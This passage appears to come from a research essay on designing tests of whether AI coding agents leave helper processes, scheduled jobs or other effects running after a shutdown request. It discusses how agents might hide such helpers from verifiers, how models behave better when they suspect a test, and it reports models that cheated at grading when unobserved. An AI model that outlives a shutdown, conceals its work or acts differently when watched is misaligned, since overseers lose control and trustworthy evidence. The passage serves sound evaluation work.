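The last two groups differ by only 1 point, with an interval from about −2.8 to 4.8, so most of the original 5-point difference would look like ordinary deadline behaviour. If the group with a report due had left effects in 32 runs instead of 50, the halt itself would be the better explanation.

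Evaluators can also vary the message to change what the halt means for the task. In one version, a colleague will take over the migration at five, so the agent has less reason to leave a helper. In another, the engineer is stopping the agent because she no longer thinks the migration is a good idea, which should matter to an agent whose goal is to do what she wants. If leftovers are equally common in every version, they are more likely to come from habit or careless engineering than from an attempt to continue the task.

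### Checking what is still running

The count will be wrong if the inspection misses an effect. The experimenter could use the independent verifier that Lu proposes, but a successful check confirms only the conditions it covered. To test for lasting effects, the verifier would have to check the scheduler, saved notes, changed settings, passwords that still work and messages sent to other systems, as well as running programs. For example, a job set for next month won't run during one simulated day, but the verifier could find it in the scheduler.

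Even running programs can be hard to find. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), a study of several command-line coding agents, found no data left behind after a task ended. But its sampling missed one of fifteen short-lived helper processes, and it didn't examine the computer's physical memory. It also found that an agent's own list of background work can be misleading. Gemini CLI identifies the shell that launched a process instead of the process itself, so the work may continue after a verifier stops everything on the list.

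Some of what remains after a shutdown will come from the harness rather than the model. Joshi suggests stopping an agent at every stage, including while it is waiting for approval or in the middle of a command, and then checking that no process it started is still alive. He also suggests repeating the stages most prone to timing errors thirty times, because these errors are intermittent. One of his own stop tests failed once in ten grouped runs, and he never found the cause. An experimenter should first measure how often the harness leaves something behind when a script replaces the model. If it leaves a process behind in 30 per cent of those runs, a 5-point rise with the model would be much harder to detect.

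The experimenter also needs to measure how often the verifier misses leftovers, which can be done by planting some in a sample of runs. If the verifier finds 80 per cent of the planted leftovers, and real ones are equally easy to find, then true counts of 30 and 55 would be recorded as 24 and 44. The difference in rates would fall from 5 percentage points to 4, which is tolerable.

Concealment is a bigger problem, because an agent that expects a halt may hide its helper better than an agent that leaves one by accident. Suppose the verifier finds all 30 leftovers in the runs without notice of the halt, but misses 25 extra ones that agents disguised in the runs with notice. Both counts are then 30, so the experimenter concludes that notice has no effect. Planted leftovers should therefore include some that a skilled person has tried to hide. It also helps to log every command somewhere the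 agent can't reach, since even a disguised process had to be started somehow.

The company's systems must be imitations because some of the effects the experimenter hopes to see would do real damage outside the test. Lu advises relaxing safeguards only inside the sandbox and keeping an outer barrier in place throughout. The experimenter may let an agent build its helper within the sandbox, but must end the test if the helper might reach anyone else's computers.

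### Recognising the test

A model that suspects a test may behave better than it otherwise would, as the blackmail experiments showed. *ShutdownMod* asked two other models to judge how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. For the two benchmarks, average scores were above 0.9 even before the shutdown request. The developers' sessions in SWE-chat averaged 0.43 before the request and 0.79 after it, so adding the request, with instructions for checking its signature, made ordinary conversations look much more like tests to the judges.

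The judges also gave real deployment transcripts an average of 0.81, so their scores aren't literal probabilities. The scores are more useful for comparing sets of transcripts, and the SWE-chat tests look about as natural as real use in that comparison. However, the scores depend on the cues the judges detected, and the tested model may detect different ones.

In the notice experiment, recognition could erase a real effect. Suppose a model never leaves anything behind when it suspects a test. It suspects one in 20 per cent of the runs without notice, and in 60 per cent of the runs with notice, because the talk of stopping it gives the test away. When it suspects nothing, it leaves effects in 7.5 per cent of runs without notice and 15 per cent with notice. The experimenter then sees

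0.8 × 7.5% = 6% without notice

0.4 × 15% = 6% with notice

and finds no difference, although notice doubles the rate whenever the model believes the situation is real.

To guard against this, the experimenter can show judges the transcripts from both groups and rewrite the messages until neither group looks more like a test than the other. The notice should be a passing remark, such as a line in a longer email about the engineer's afternoon. Real developers' sessions would be a good starting point, but the experimenter would have to rebuild the systems they ran on, because a transcript doesn't include any machines to inspect. A developer with access to the model's internals can also suppress its representation of being tested, as Anthropic's researchers did with Sonnet 4.5, and see whether the gap between the groups widens.

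Inspecting an agent can also reveal to it that it is being tested. In the peer-preservation experiments, some models graded honestly when they thought people were watching and cheated when they thought nobody was. Lu would keep all monitoring outside the agent's control loop, so that no finding reaches the agent or any storage it can read. The verifier should therefore run its checks after the halt, when the agent can no longer react, and the experimenter should erase all traces of those checks before the next run.
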